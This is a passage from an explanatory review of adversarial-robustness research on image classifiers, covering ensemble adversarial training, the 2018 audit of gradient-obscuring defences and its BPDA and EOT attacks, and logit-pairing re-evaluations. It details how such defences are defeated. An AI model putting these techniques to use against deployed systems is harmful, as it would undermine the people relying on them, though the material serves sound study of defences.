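Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial examples computed on a network trained on one-step attacks were also less effective against a different, undefended network. They tested this on ImageNet, using Step-LL with ε = 16/256. Examples computed on an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 caused an undefended Inception v3, a smaller network, to misclassify 42.1% of images. Examples computed on the adversarially trained version of Inception ResNet v2 caused it to misclassify 35.1%, compared with 22.0% for unaltered images. Simple overfitting doesn't explain this drop, because if the trained network had only memorised the patterns that FGSM adds, examples computed on it should still fool other networks as well as before.

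They also compared Step-LL with an iterative attack on 1,000 random test images. Step-LL reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss in the ordinary Inception v3 and 7% in the one trained on one-step attacks. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Step-LL therefore approximated the worst case poorly even in the ordinary network, and training made the approximation worse. The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, whereas in distilled networks the gradient had vanished. Plots of the loss showed sharp curvature close to the image.

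In another experiment, the researchers counted how many mutually perpendicular changes, all aligned with the gradient, would fool the trained network on each of 500 images. With ε of 10/256 or more, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the others. So although the network was robust to gradient-based changes on average, it was extremely vulnerable on a minority of images.

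Transferred examples gave the strongest evidence against the earlier claim of black-box robustness. The table shows the percentage of images each network misclassified, so a higher number means a stronger attack. "Trained" means trained on Step-LL examples.

| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
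| Step-LL on the network itself | 69.6 | 26.6 | 50.7 | 21.4 |
| Step-LL transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| Random step, then Step-LL | 80.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 37.5 |
| Two-step iterative Step-LL | 86.3 | 58.3 | 69.9 | 41.6 |

The direct one-step attack is much more effective than the transferred one against ordinary networks, but less effective against adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training did reduce the damage from transferred examples, so it gave some real protection, but much less than the results of the direct attack would imply.

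### A random step before the gradient step

The two lower rows of the table use attacks on the network itself. Since the misleading curvature lies close to the image, Tramèr and colleagues proposed moving a short distance away before computing the gradient. Their attack, R+FGSM, draws a random sign for each pixel and takes two steps:

x′ = x + α · (random signs)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∂L/∂x at x′)

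The total change stays within ε, and the attack computes only one gradient, as FGSM does. The version in the table, R+Step-LL, applies the same idea to Step-LL with α = ε/2.

In the one-dimensional example, the random step moves to δ = −0.5 or δ = 0.5 with equal probability. The slope is −0.5 at both points, so the next step goes in the negative direction. From −0.5 it reaches δ = −1, where the loss is at its maximum of 2, and from 0.5 it returns to δ = 0, where the loss is 1, for an average loss of 1.5. A two-step attack without randomness moves from 0 to 0.5 and back to 0, for a loss of 1. It computes twice as many gradients but reaches a lower loss than the randomized attack does on average, because its first step follows the misleading slope at δ = 0.

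A random step followed by a gradient step also fooled the trained Inception v3 more often than two gradient steps did (64.8% of images versus 58.3%). Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the network's local gradients were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. But two gradient steps did better against their other trained ImageNet network, Inception ResNet v2. The random step also strengthened the one-step attack on the undefended networks, which suggests that the loss is generally less smooth near the images.

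On MNIST, the researchers adversarially trained one architecture with and without input dropout, which removes random pixels during training. Without dropout, the network misclassified 4.3% of images under FGSM and 40.6% under R+FGSM. With dropout, it misclassified 11.6% and 11.1%. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have made the network without dropout look more robust. The researchers presumed that dropout made the training perturbations more varied. However, it helped their other architectures only marginally, and they left it out on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it greatly reduces accuracy there.

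Training on R+FGSM did not solve the problem either. An MNIST network trained this way classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training uses one or more additional networks that have already been trained and whose weights stay fixed. For each batch, the trainer randomly chooses either one of these networks or the one in training to compute the perturbations. Changing the new network's weights cannot weaken a perturbation from a fixed network, so on those batches the new network can lower the loss only by classifying the perturbed images correctly.

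The method relies on attacks transferring between networks, so that perturbations from a fixed network can be used to estimate the worst case for the network in training. Tramèr and colleagues also derived a bound on the error under future transfer attacks, but it holds only when those attacks are not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training.

They tested the trained networks with 20 attacks, including FGSM, R+Step-LL and PGD, transferred from three networks not used in training. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified, with the most successful transferred attack in the last column.

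| Network and training | Unaltered | Own Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
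| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Ensemble training reduced errors from transferred attacks but slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Errors under the direct one-step attack rose, partly because the networks had seen fewer such examples in training. Adding a third fixed network helped only marginally against transferred attacks and made the direct attack much more effective. The researchers concluded that most of the benefit came from separating the attack from the network in training, and little from the variety of perturbations.

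The method also reduced masking. On Inception v3, Step-LL reached 7% of the iterative attack's loss after ordinary one-step training, 13% when the method used two fixed networks, and 18% when it used three. With no adversarial training, the figure was 19%. An attack with two gradient steps was again stronger than one with a random step followed by a gradient step.

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences at the NIPS machine-learning conference, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on an easy set of images. Attackers in that round had no access to the network. The researchers then released the network, and most of the leading entries in the final built on it. The overall winner averaged 95.3% accuracy in the final, but one attack reduced this to 11.8%. Another entry, which randomly altered each image before passing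 it to the released network, remained at least 53.6% accurate against every submitted attack, including some that targeted the released network with full knowledge of its weights.

### Why ensemble training did not stop white-box attacks

These successes were against attackers who can only transfer examples. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that a white-box attacker could still defeat ensemble-trained networks with iterative Step-LL or R+Step-LL, at error rates similar to those for ordinary one-step training. Mądry and colleagues wrote that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks, but gave no figures. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists R+FGSM as a way around the defence. Even without the weights, an attacker who can read a hosted model's scores could estimate its gradient by making small changes to the input, then run R+FGSM.

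Ensemble training made the input gradient more informative, but multi-step attacks could still find adversarial examples. The absence of strong masking is therefore not evidence of robustness, since an undefended network also has a useful gradient. The network being trained cannot easily weaken perturbations computed on a fixed network. However, these are not the worst perturbations for the new network, and training on them does little to protect it against those that are.

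Training on a multi-step attack against the current network addresses those cases directly. It had worked for Mądry and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Kurakin and colleagues had tried iterative examples on ImageNet without benefit and suspected that much larger networks were necessary. The amount of computation was another obstacle, because every attack step requires another full round of backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradient. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which describes its work as the first to bring PGD training to ImageNet, spread the computation over 53 workers.

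## 2018: The audit of published defences and the designs that obscure gradients

By 2018, most designers of defences tested them against strong iterative attacks, as Carlini and Wagner had asked, and several reported high robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine of these defences, all from papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by a defence's design. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially. The audit won a best paper award at ICML, another leading conference.

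### How the audit chose and attacked the defences

Athalye and colleagues counted 13 papers on defences accepted at ICLR 2018. They chose the nine that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. This excluded two defences with mathematical guarantees, as well as ensemble adversarial training, whose designers claimed only black-box robustness.

The attacker in the audit had white-box access. If a defence made random choices, the attacker knew their distribution but not the choices themselves. The researchers kept to the norm and perturbation budget in each paper, since larger changes would not have contradicted the designers' claims. They ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent. On ImageNet they picked a random wrong class for each of 1,000 images and tried to make the network predict it, because mistaking a German shepherd for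 a Doberman is weak evidence that a network lacks robustness.

The table compares accuracy, in percent, under the designers' strongest attack and under the audit's attack. A dash means the audit lists no claimed accuracy.

| Defence | What it does | Data and budget | Claimed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 50 | 0 |
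| The same, with adversarial training | | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 80 | 30 |
| Input transformations | Compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet, normalised ℓ2 0.01 | over 60 | 0 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images that lie unusually far from their neighbours | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | – | 5 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | – | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 32.8 | 0 |
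| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable pixel values | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 70 to over 95 | 55 |
| PGD adversarial training | Trains on multi-step adversarial examples | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46 | 47 |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on examples from an earlier network as well | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 16 | 15 |

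Defense-GAN is the one that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially. They count PixelDefend as completely broken, although it kept 9% accuracy.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative or that causes numerical errors. One such step is thermometer encoding, which compares each pixel value with a series of thresholds and writes a 1 for every threshold the value exceeds and a 0 for the rest. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where the code jumps. Jacob Buckman and colleagues proposed the method in *Thermometer Encoding* to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They reported that it raised accuracy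 on MNIST under the strongest known white-box attack from 93.20% to 94.30%.

Buckman's team couldn't run PGD directly on such a network, so they built an attack that works on the encoded values. Under this attack, the network had 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 80% if it had been adversarially trained against the same attack. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the 80% to 67%, so the team's own attack was missing adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list this among several warning signs of masking.

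They attacked the defence with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended network as usual to get its output. When computing the gradient, which works backwards from the output to the input, the attacker replaces the troublesome step with a similar function that has a useful derivative. If a defence applies a step g that barely changes the image, so that g(x) ≈ x, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The approximation is then

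∂L(g(x))/∂x ≈ ∂L(u)/∂u, evaluated at u = g(x)

Suppose a defence rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to the three-input classifier from the first section, with z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃. The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) gives z = 0.5 and is classified correctly. Rounding has a derivative of zero there, so PGD never changes the input. With BPDA, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the rounded input, (−0.755, 1.133, −0.378), and moves each coordinate in the direction of its gradient's sign. The table shows two steps of 0.03.

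| | Input | After rounding | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.60, 0.30, 0.20) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| Step 1 | (0.57, 0.33, 0.17) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | (0.54, 0.36, 0.14) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | −0.1 |

The first step appears to have no effect, but the second changes the classifier's answer. An attacker who left out the rounding altogether would have computed z = 0.14 after the second step and concluded that the attack had failed. Rounding makes the classifier easier to fool in this case, because without it the attacker would need a budget of more than 0.083.

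Against real defences, the attack must also use the true step on the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement on both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend. Because each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, the attack often needs more steps than usual.

The attack on thermometer encoding replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp that starts at the threshold and rises with the pixel value. This reduced accuracy to 1% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, no better than an ordinary network. A network that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The encoding had made adversarial training less effective because the network had trained against a weak attack.

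One defence detected adversarial examples by their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours are distributed. Its designers tried to evade the detector by adding the LID score to the attack's loss, but never succeeded. The score has a gradient, but that gradient depends on which images are currently the nearest neighbours, and those change as the attack alters the image. Athalye and colleagues instead ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

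### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. Cihang Xie and colleagues defended an ImageNet classifier this way. They enlarged each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and filled the rest with zeros. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position, and a change that fools the classifier under one combination may not fool it under another.

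The designers had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack had overfitted to the combinations in its set. They used expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye had introduced with other co-authors in 2017. EOT optimises the average result over all the random choices the defence might make:

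∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ f(tᵢ(x)), with t₁, …, t_k drawn from T

Here T is the distribution of random transformations, t is one transformation drawn from it, and f is the output the attacker wants to change. Because of this equality, the attacker can average gradients instead of differentiating the average. The attacker draws k new transformations at every step, and so does not need to try all 12,528.

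A small example shows why averaging helps. Suppose the derivative for one pixel is +3 in 40% of runs and −1 in the other 60%. Its average is +0.6, so the attacker should raise the pixel. A single run gives the right sign only 40% of the time, but the average of ten runs gives it about 83% of the time. Over many steps, the remaining errors largely cancel out.

EOT reduced the accuracy of Xie's defence from 32.8% to 0.0% and made the network assign every image to the wrong class the attacker had chosen. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the defended network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

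EOT and BPDA broke the input transformations proposed by Chuan Guo and colleagues. BPDA with the identity function was enough to break JPEG compression and the reduction of colour levels, and EOT alone was enough for random cropping and rescaling. The two strongest transformations are both random and non-differentiable. One drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and the other, known as quilting, rebuilds the image from patches of clean images. Against these, the attack used both techniques and succeeded on every image.

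### An error in the audit

One of the nine results was based on a mistake. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (SAP; Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2018) proposed switching off random units inside a trained network. In each layer, SAP draws a unit at random r times, favouring units with larger outputs. It keeps the units drawn at least once and sets the others to zero. A unit with probability p of being picked on each draw survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ, and SAP divides the unit's output by this number to keep its average unchanged.

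Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten runs of SAP at every step. They also had to fix exploding gradients, which were caused by dividing by survival probabilities close to zero. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. They criticised SAP's designers for testing only single gradient steps, although the published SAP paper also includes an iterative attack and averages gradients over several runs.

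Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the audit had tested a weakened version of the defence. The original method averages the network's outputs over several runs, but the audit's version used only one. To keep accuracy on unaltered images at about 83%, the audit had doubled the number of draws, so fewer units dropped out. In a layer of 100 equally active units, each unit has a 63% chance of being kept with 100 draws and an 87% chance with 200.

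The audit's attack on the correct version, which averaged 100 runs, reached the chosen wrong class for fewer than half the images, even after more than 10,000 steps. But examples computed on the same network without pruning succeeded 70% of the time, which suggested that masking was still hiding adversarial examples. Dhillon and Carlini then applied BPDA, keeping the pruning on the forward pass but leaving it out of the gradient computation, and SAP's accuracy fell to 0.1%.

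The audit was therefore right about SAP, but its evidence was wrong. Carlini, who had written the faulty version, took sole responsibility. He and Dhillon noted that nobody would have found the error if both teams had not released their code. They also warned that BPDA uses an incorrect gradient and often weakens an attack unless applied very carefully.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

To compute a gradient through a long chain of operations, the attacker multiplies the derivatives of all the operations. If each of 3,072 operations multiplied the gradient by 0.9, the gradient would shrink to about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its original size. With a factor of 1.1, it would grow about 10¹²⁷-fold. The attacker can't use the gradient in either case.

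Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) argued in *PixelDefend* that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they look improbable compared with the training images. Their defence uses PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. PixelDefend works through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 levels of the original, on a scale of 0 to 255. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so to differentiate this procedure an attacker has to follow the gradient back through thousands of predictions, each of which depends on earlier ones.

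Song and colleagues tried this themselves. Their attack took about 10 hours for 100 images and returned them unchanged because the gradients vanished. They took the failure as evidence that adversarial examples for the whole system are hard to find, but promised to release their code and invited others to attack it. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to treat the purification step as the identity when computing gradients, which avoids the long chain and reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%. They also found that adding PixelDefend to a network trained on PGD examples did not make it more robust. Song's team had reported 70% accuracy when combining PixelDefend with FGSM training.

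An attack on Defense-GAN can avoid the same problem through a change of variables. The defence includes a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image resembling a handwritten digit. Before classifying an image x, the defence searches for the z whose generated image is closest to x, then gives the classifier G(z) instead of x. This search takes many steps of gradient descent from several starting points, and differentiating through all of them gives poor gradients. When the designers attacked the defence this way, they fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on how much the image could change.

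Athalye and colleagues searched over z directly instead of over images:

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original, and ℓ is low when the classifier gets the generated image wrong. If the defence always found the closest generated image, it would return such an image unchanged, because the generator can produce it. The attacker therefore has to differentiate only the generator, once per step, and not the defence's search. The attack ran for 50,000 steps per image, which took less than a minute, and found adversarial examples for every image. The average change was 1.46 times as large as the change needed to fool the same classifier without a defence.

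However, these examples failed against the actual defence. Its search is imperfect and often moves a generated image to a different one, which undoes the attack. The researchers used BPDA instead, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 55%. *Defense-GAN* (2018) had warned that a badly trained generator would weaken the defence. But the change-of-variables attack suggests that the defence's remaining accuracy came partly from flaws in its search.

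### The defences that survived, and the designers' replies

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy claimed for either form of adversarial training. Their attack left a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with 47% accuracy, about a point more than the attack of Mądry and colleagues had. Athalye's team believed that PGD training does not obfuscate gradients, because gradient attacks still succeeded on many images and Mądry's team had already run the tests for masking that they recommended. But they cautioned that nobody had made the method work at the scale of ImageNet, and that training on ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other norms.

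The audit did not refute the robustness claim for cascade adversarial training, but that claim was much weaker than the one for PGD training. In its original evaluation, cascade adversarial training reached only 16% accuracy against a strong attack at ε = 0.015, where PGD training kept more than 70%.

Before publishing, Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the designers. The LID team replied that they had never intended their detector as a defence. Guo's team suggested that their transformations might be more robust against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. This claim is narrower than the one in their paper. Athalye and colleagues also hold that a threat model must let the attacker know which techniques the defender uses.

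### Logit pairing: masking from a term in the training loss

In the months after the audit appeared, Harini Kannan and colleagues set out to make PGD training work on ImageNet. Their defence in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* adds a term to the training loss:

J(θ) + λ · (1/m) · Σ ‖ f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ) ‖²

J is the usual adversarial training loss, f(xᵢ) and f(x̃ᵢ) are the logits of a clean image and its adversarial version, and λ is the weight of the new term. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network that both images belong to the same class, but not that one is an altered version of the other. The designers expected the new term to make the network rely on meaningful features of the image.

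"Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the pairing term. The attacks could change each pixel by at most ε = 16/255 and took up to ten steps towards a chosen wrong class. The paper also proposed two methods that require less computation because they need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of randomly chosen clean images more alike, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. With squeezing, a digit classifier scored 86.4% under PGD, not far below the 93.2% from adversarial training.

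None of these networks contains a rounding step, a random choice or a long chain of predictions that an attacker could bypass. As with the loss in one-step training, the pairing term can be small either because the network is robust or because the attack misses the harmful changes. The masking therefore resembles learned masking, although it came from a term the designers added on purpose.

*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) began with the code that Kannan's team had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps or until it converged. It reached the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy fell to 0.1%.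 Plots showed that the loss near some images was lower and bumpier than in an ordinary network. Attacks on the paired network took more steps, but at this budget both networks ended with roughly 0% accuracy.

Kannan's team acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from models they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but it does not directly refute the published figure of 27.9%.

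Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that the defence departs from the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. It trains partly on clean images, and its adversarial examples aim at a particular wrong class instead of maximising the loss. The designers had justified targeted attacks by citing the audit, which recommends them for ImageNet. But that advice was for attackers, because reaching a chosen class is harder than causing any error. A defence claimed to be robust should withstand attacks that accept any wrong class.

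Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three methods on three datasets. They first searched for the most effective step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starting points. The table gives accuracy in percent. The short attack takes 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets, and the long attack takes 200 steps on MNIST and 400 on the others. The last column uses 10,000 random starts per image on MNIST and 100 on the others. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

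| Data and network | Short attack, one start | Long attack, one start | Long attack, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| MNIST, PGD training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, released adversarial logit pairing model | 31.8 | 10.0 | 3.6 |
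| Tiny ImageNet, PGD training | 25.5 | 19.5 | 16.3 |

On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the short attack gives the wrong ranking of the networks' robustness. On MNIST, the full attack computes two million gradients per image, compared with 40 for the short attack, but lowers the accuracy of the network trained with PGD by only about seven points more. Mosbach and colleagues found that the loss around an image in a paired or squeezed network can have many local peaks where an attack gets stuck. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to an adversarial example.

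The gradient-free attack SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points, did not expose the problem either. It left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy. Like PGD, SPSA is designed to increase the loss step by step, and Mosbach's team ran it from only one starting point.

Adversarial logit pairing may still add a little real robustness. In networks trained on half clean and half adversarial images, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny ImageNet. In networks trained only on adversarial images, it changed accuracy by −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains were real or whether the distorted loss still kept their attack from finding adversarial examples.

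## 2017–2019: Large weights, negative biases and units that give no gradient

PGD training kept its claimed accuracy in the 2018 audit, but that claim covered only ℓ∞ changes. The best-known PGD-trained network, the MNIST digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, had masked gradients under other norms. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) traced the masking to a few first-layer filters whose negative biases keep their output at zero until a pixel passes a fixed brightness. The same filters contribute to the network's real robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

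### How weights and biases set a threshold

A ReLU unit with one input x, a positive weight w and a negative bias b has its threshold at x = −b/w, where wx + b equals zero. The output and its slope are zero below the threshold, and the output rises with slope w above it.

Multiplying w and b by the same number greater than 1 leaves the threshold unchanged and makes the rise steeper. The table compares two units that both have a threshold of 0.3.

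| Input x | Total (w = 0.6, b = −0.18) | Output | Total (w = 100, b = −30) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.18 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| 0.29 | −0.006 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 1 | 1 |

At 0.29, both units have a derivative of zero, although raising the input by another 0.02 would switch either of them on. With the large weight, the output then rises so steeply that the loss can look like a step. But if the next layer's weights on the second unit are 167 times smaller, the two networks compute the same function and have the same input gradient everywhere. Whether a gradient is masked therefore depends on where the threshold lies relative to the pixel's value and the attacker's budget, not on the size of the weight or bias alone.

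The same reasoning applies to a unit with many inputs. Suppose its total at the original image is s = w·x + b, which is negative. With a budget of ε, the most an attacker can add to this total is

- ε · ‖w‖₁ for an ℓ∞ budget,
- ε · ‖w‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget,
- ε · max |wᵢ| for an ℓ1 budget.

(Limits on pixel values can lower these figures.) If s plus the relevant amount is at or below zero, no permitted change can switch the unit on, so none affects its output. If the sum is above zero, some permitted change switches the unit on, but the derivative at the original image is still zero. A unit can meet the first condition for one norm and the second for another.

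### Three filters in a robust digit classifier

The network of Mądry and colleagues begins with a convolutional layer that applies 32 small filters across the image. Each filter uses the same weights and bias at every position. The researchers inspected the network's weights because it was so robust. They compared an ordinarily trained network with two adversarially trained ones that differed from each other only in their random initial weights.

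Both robust networks used only 3 of the 32 filters, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. The output of such a filter depends on one pixel at each position, so the layer produces three copies of the image, each with its darker pixels set to zero.

Tramèr and Boneh measured the three filters with the largest weights in one of the two networks. Two have a threshold of 0.3, with weights of about 0.6 and 1.34, and the third has a threshold of 0.7 and a weight of about 0.86. The first filter computes ReLU(0.6 · (x − 0.3)), so its bias is −0.18. The other two biases are about −0.40 and −0.60. All these values are modest, and the weights are large only compared with those of the other 29 filters. Mądry and colleagues describe those 29 filters as unused, while Tramèr and Boneh say they have very small weights.

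The robust networks differed from the ordinary one in later layers too. The second layer had fewer weights that mattered, but these covered a wider range of values. In the last layer, the biases for the ten digits were far from equal, with a similar pattern in both robust networks. Mądry and colleagues suggested that some digits are especially vulnerable to attack and that the networks had learned to predict them less readily.

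Adversarial training alone produced all of these features. The researchers also tried building them into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test image. Thresholding filters are therefore not enough to make a network robust. Since PGD succeeded, the hand-built features also hadn't masked the gradient for ℓ∞ attacks.

### Why the filters resist ℓ∞ changes

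Most MNIST pixels are either 0 (the background) or 1 (the pen stroke). With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a background pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a stroke pixel to no less than 0.7. The table gives the three filters' outputs at these values.

| Pixel value | 0.6 · (x − 0.3) | 1.34 · (x − 0.3) | 0.86 · (x − 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0 |
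| 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

The filters block every permitted change to a background pixel. This makes ℓ∞ attacks much less effective, because they rely on small contributions from many pixels. The protection is real, since it follows from the range of values a pixel can take and doesn't depend on the attack used.

Changes to stroke pixels do pass through the filters, but each filter has a constant slope between 0.7 and 1, so the gradient accurately describes how these changes affect the first layer. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that the loss under ℓ∞ attacks is flat but smooth, which PGD can follow.

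Several results support this conclusion. Tramèr and Boneh trained their own network with the same architecture on ℓ∞ PGD examples. Its accuracy was 91.1% under PGD and 98.5% under Boundary Attack++, which uses only the network's final decisions. If the ℓ∞ gradient were masked, the attack without gradients would probably have done better than PGD. Mądry and colleagues had also run PGD from 100,000 random starting points for individual test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Mosbach and colleagues had also used many random starts without breaking a PGD-trained MNIST network.

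Grey pixels at the edges of a stroke are an exception. An attacker can raise a pixel from 0.2 to 0.5, past the threshold of 0.3, but the thresholding filters have no slope at 0.2. PGD's random starts help because they are drawn uniformly from the permitted range, so a third of them put this pixel above 0.3, where the filters have a usable slope.

### Why the same filters mask ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks

Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 10. Turning n background pixels fully on changes the image by √n in the ℓ2 norm and by n in the ℓ1 norm, so the attacker can turn on four pixels with the ℓ2 budget and ten with the ℓ1 budget. These budgets allow less total change than the ℓ∞ budget, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 amounts to 8.4 in the ℓ2 norm and 235 in the ℓ1 norm. But they let the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels and push those well past the thresholds.

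It is hard to choose which four pixels to change. Every background pixel starts at 0, where the thresholding filters have no slope, so their gradient can't be used to find four that would change the network's answer. An image with 600 background pixels has about 5.3 billion possible sets of four.

The input gradient at these pixels isn't exactly zero, because the small-weight filters still pass on a weak signal. This signal can lead the attack to the wrong pixels. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly as long as the following margin is positive:

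m = 1 − 2 · ReLU(a − 0.3) − 0.01 · b

Here a and b are two background pixels, both with value 0. Pixel a acts through a thresholding filter and pixel b through a small-weight filter.

| Change | a | b | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both pixels raised by 0.3 (ℓ∞ budget of 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.997 |
| ℓ2 PGD from the original image (budget of 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Best ℓ2 attack (budget of 1) | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |

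The network is robust to the ℓ∞ attacker but only appears robust to the ℓ2 attacker. At the starting point, the margin has a slope of −0.01 with respect to *b* and zero with respect to *a*, so PGD uses its whole budget on *b*, even though turning on *a* instead would change the classifier's answer.

In the ℓ2 case, random starts help little on a real digit image. A random change with an ℓ2 length of 2, spread over 784 pixels, alters a typical pixel by about 0.07, far less than the 0.3 needed. In the ℓ∞ case, every pixel gets its own random change of up to 0.3.

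Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two test images, one for each norm. In both cases, a gradient-free attack had found an adversarial example in a direction perpendicular to the one PGD explored, and the loss rose in sharp steps. These steps and the filter weights fit their explanation but don't prove that the filters cause the masking. BPDA, the audit's method of replacing a troublesome operation when computing the gradient, would be a more direct test. In the two-pixel example, treating the ReLU's slope as 1 everywhere would give a slope of −2 for a, and the attack would raise the right pixel.

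### Accuracy under the two kinds of attack

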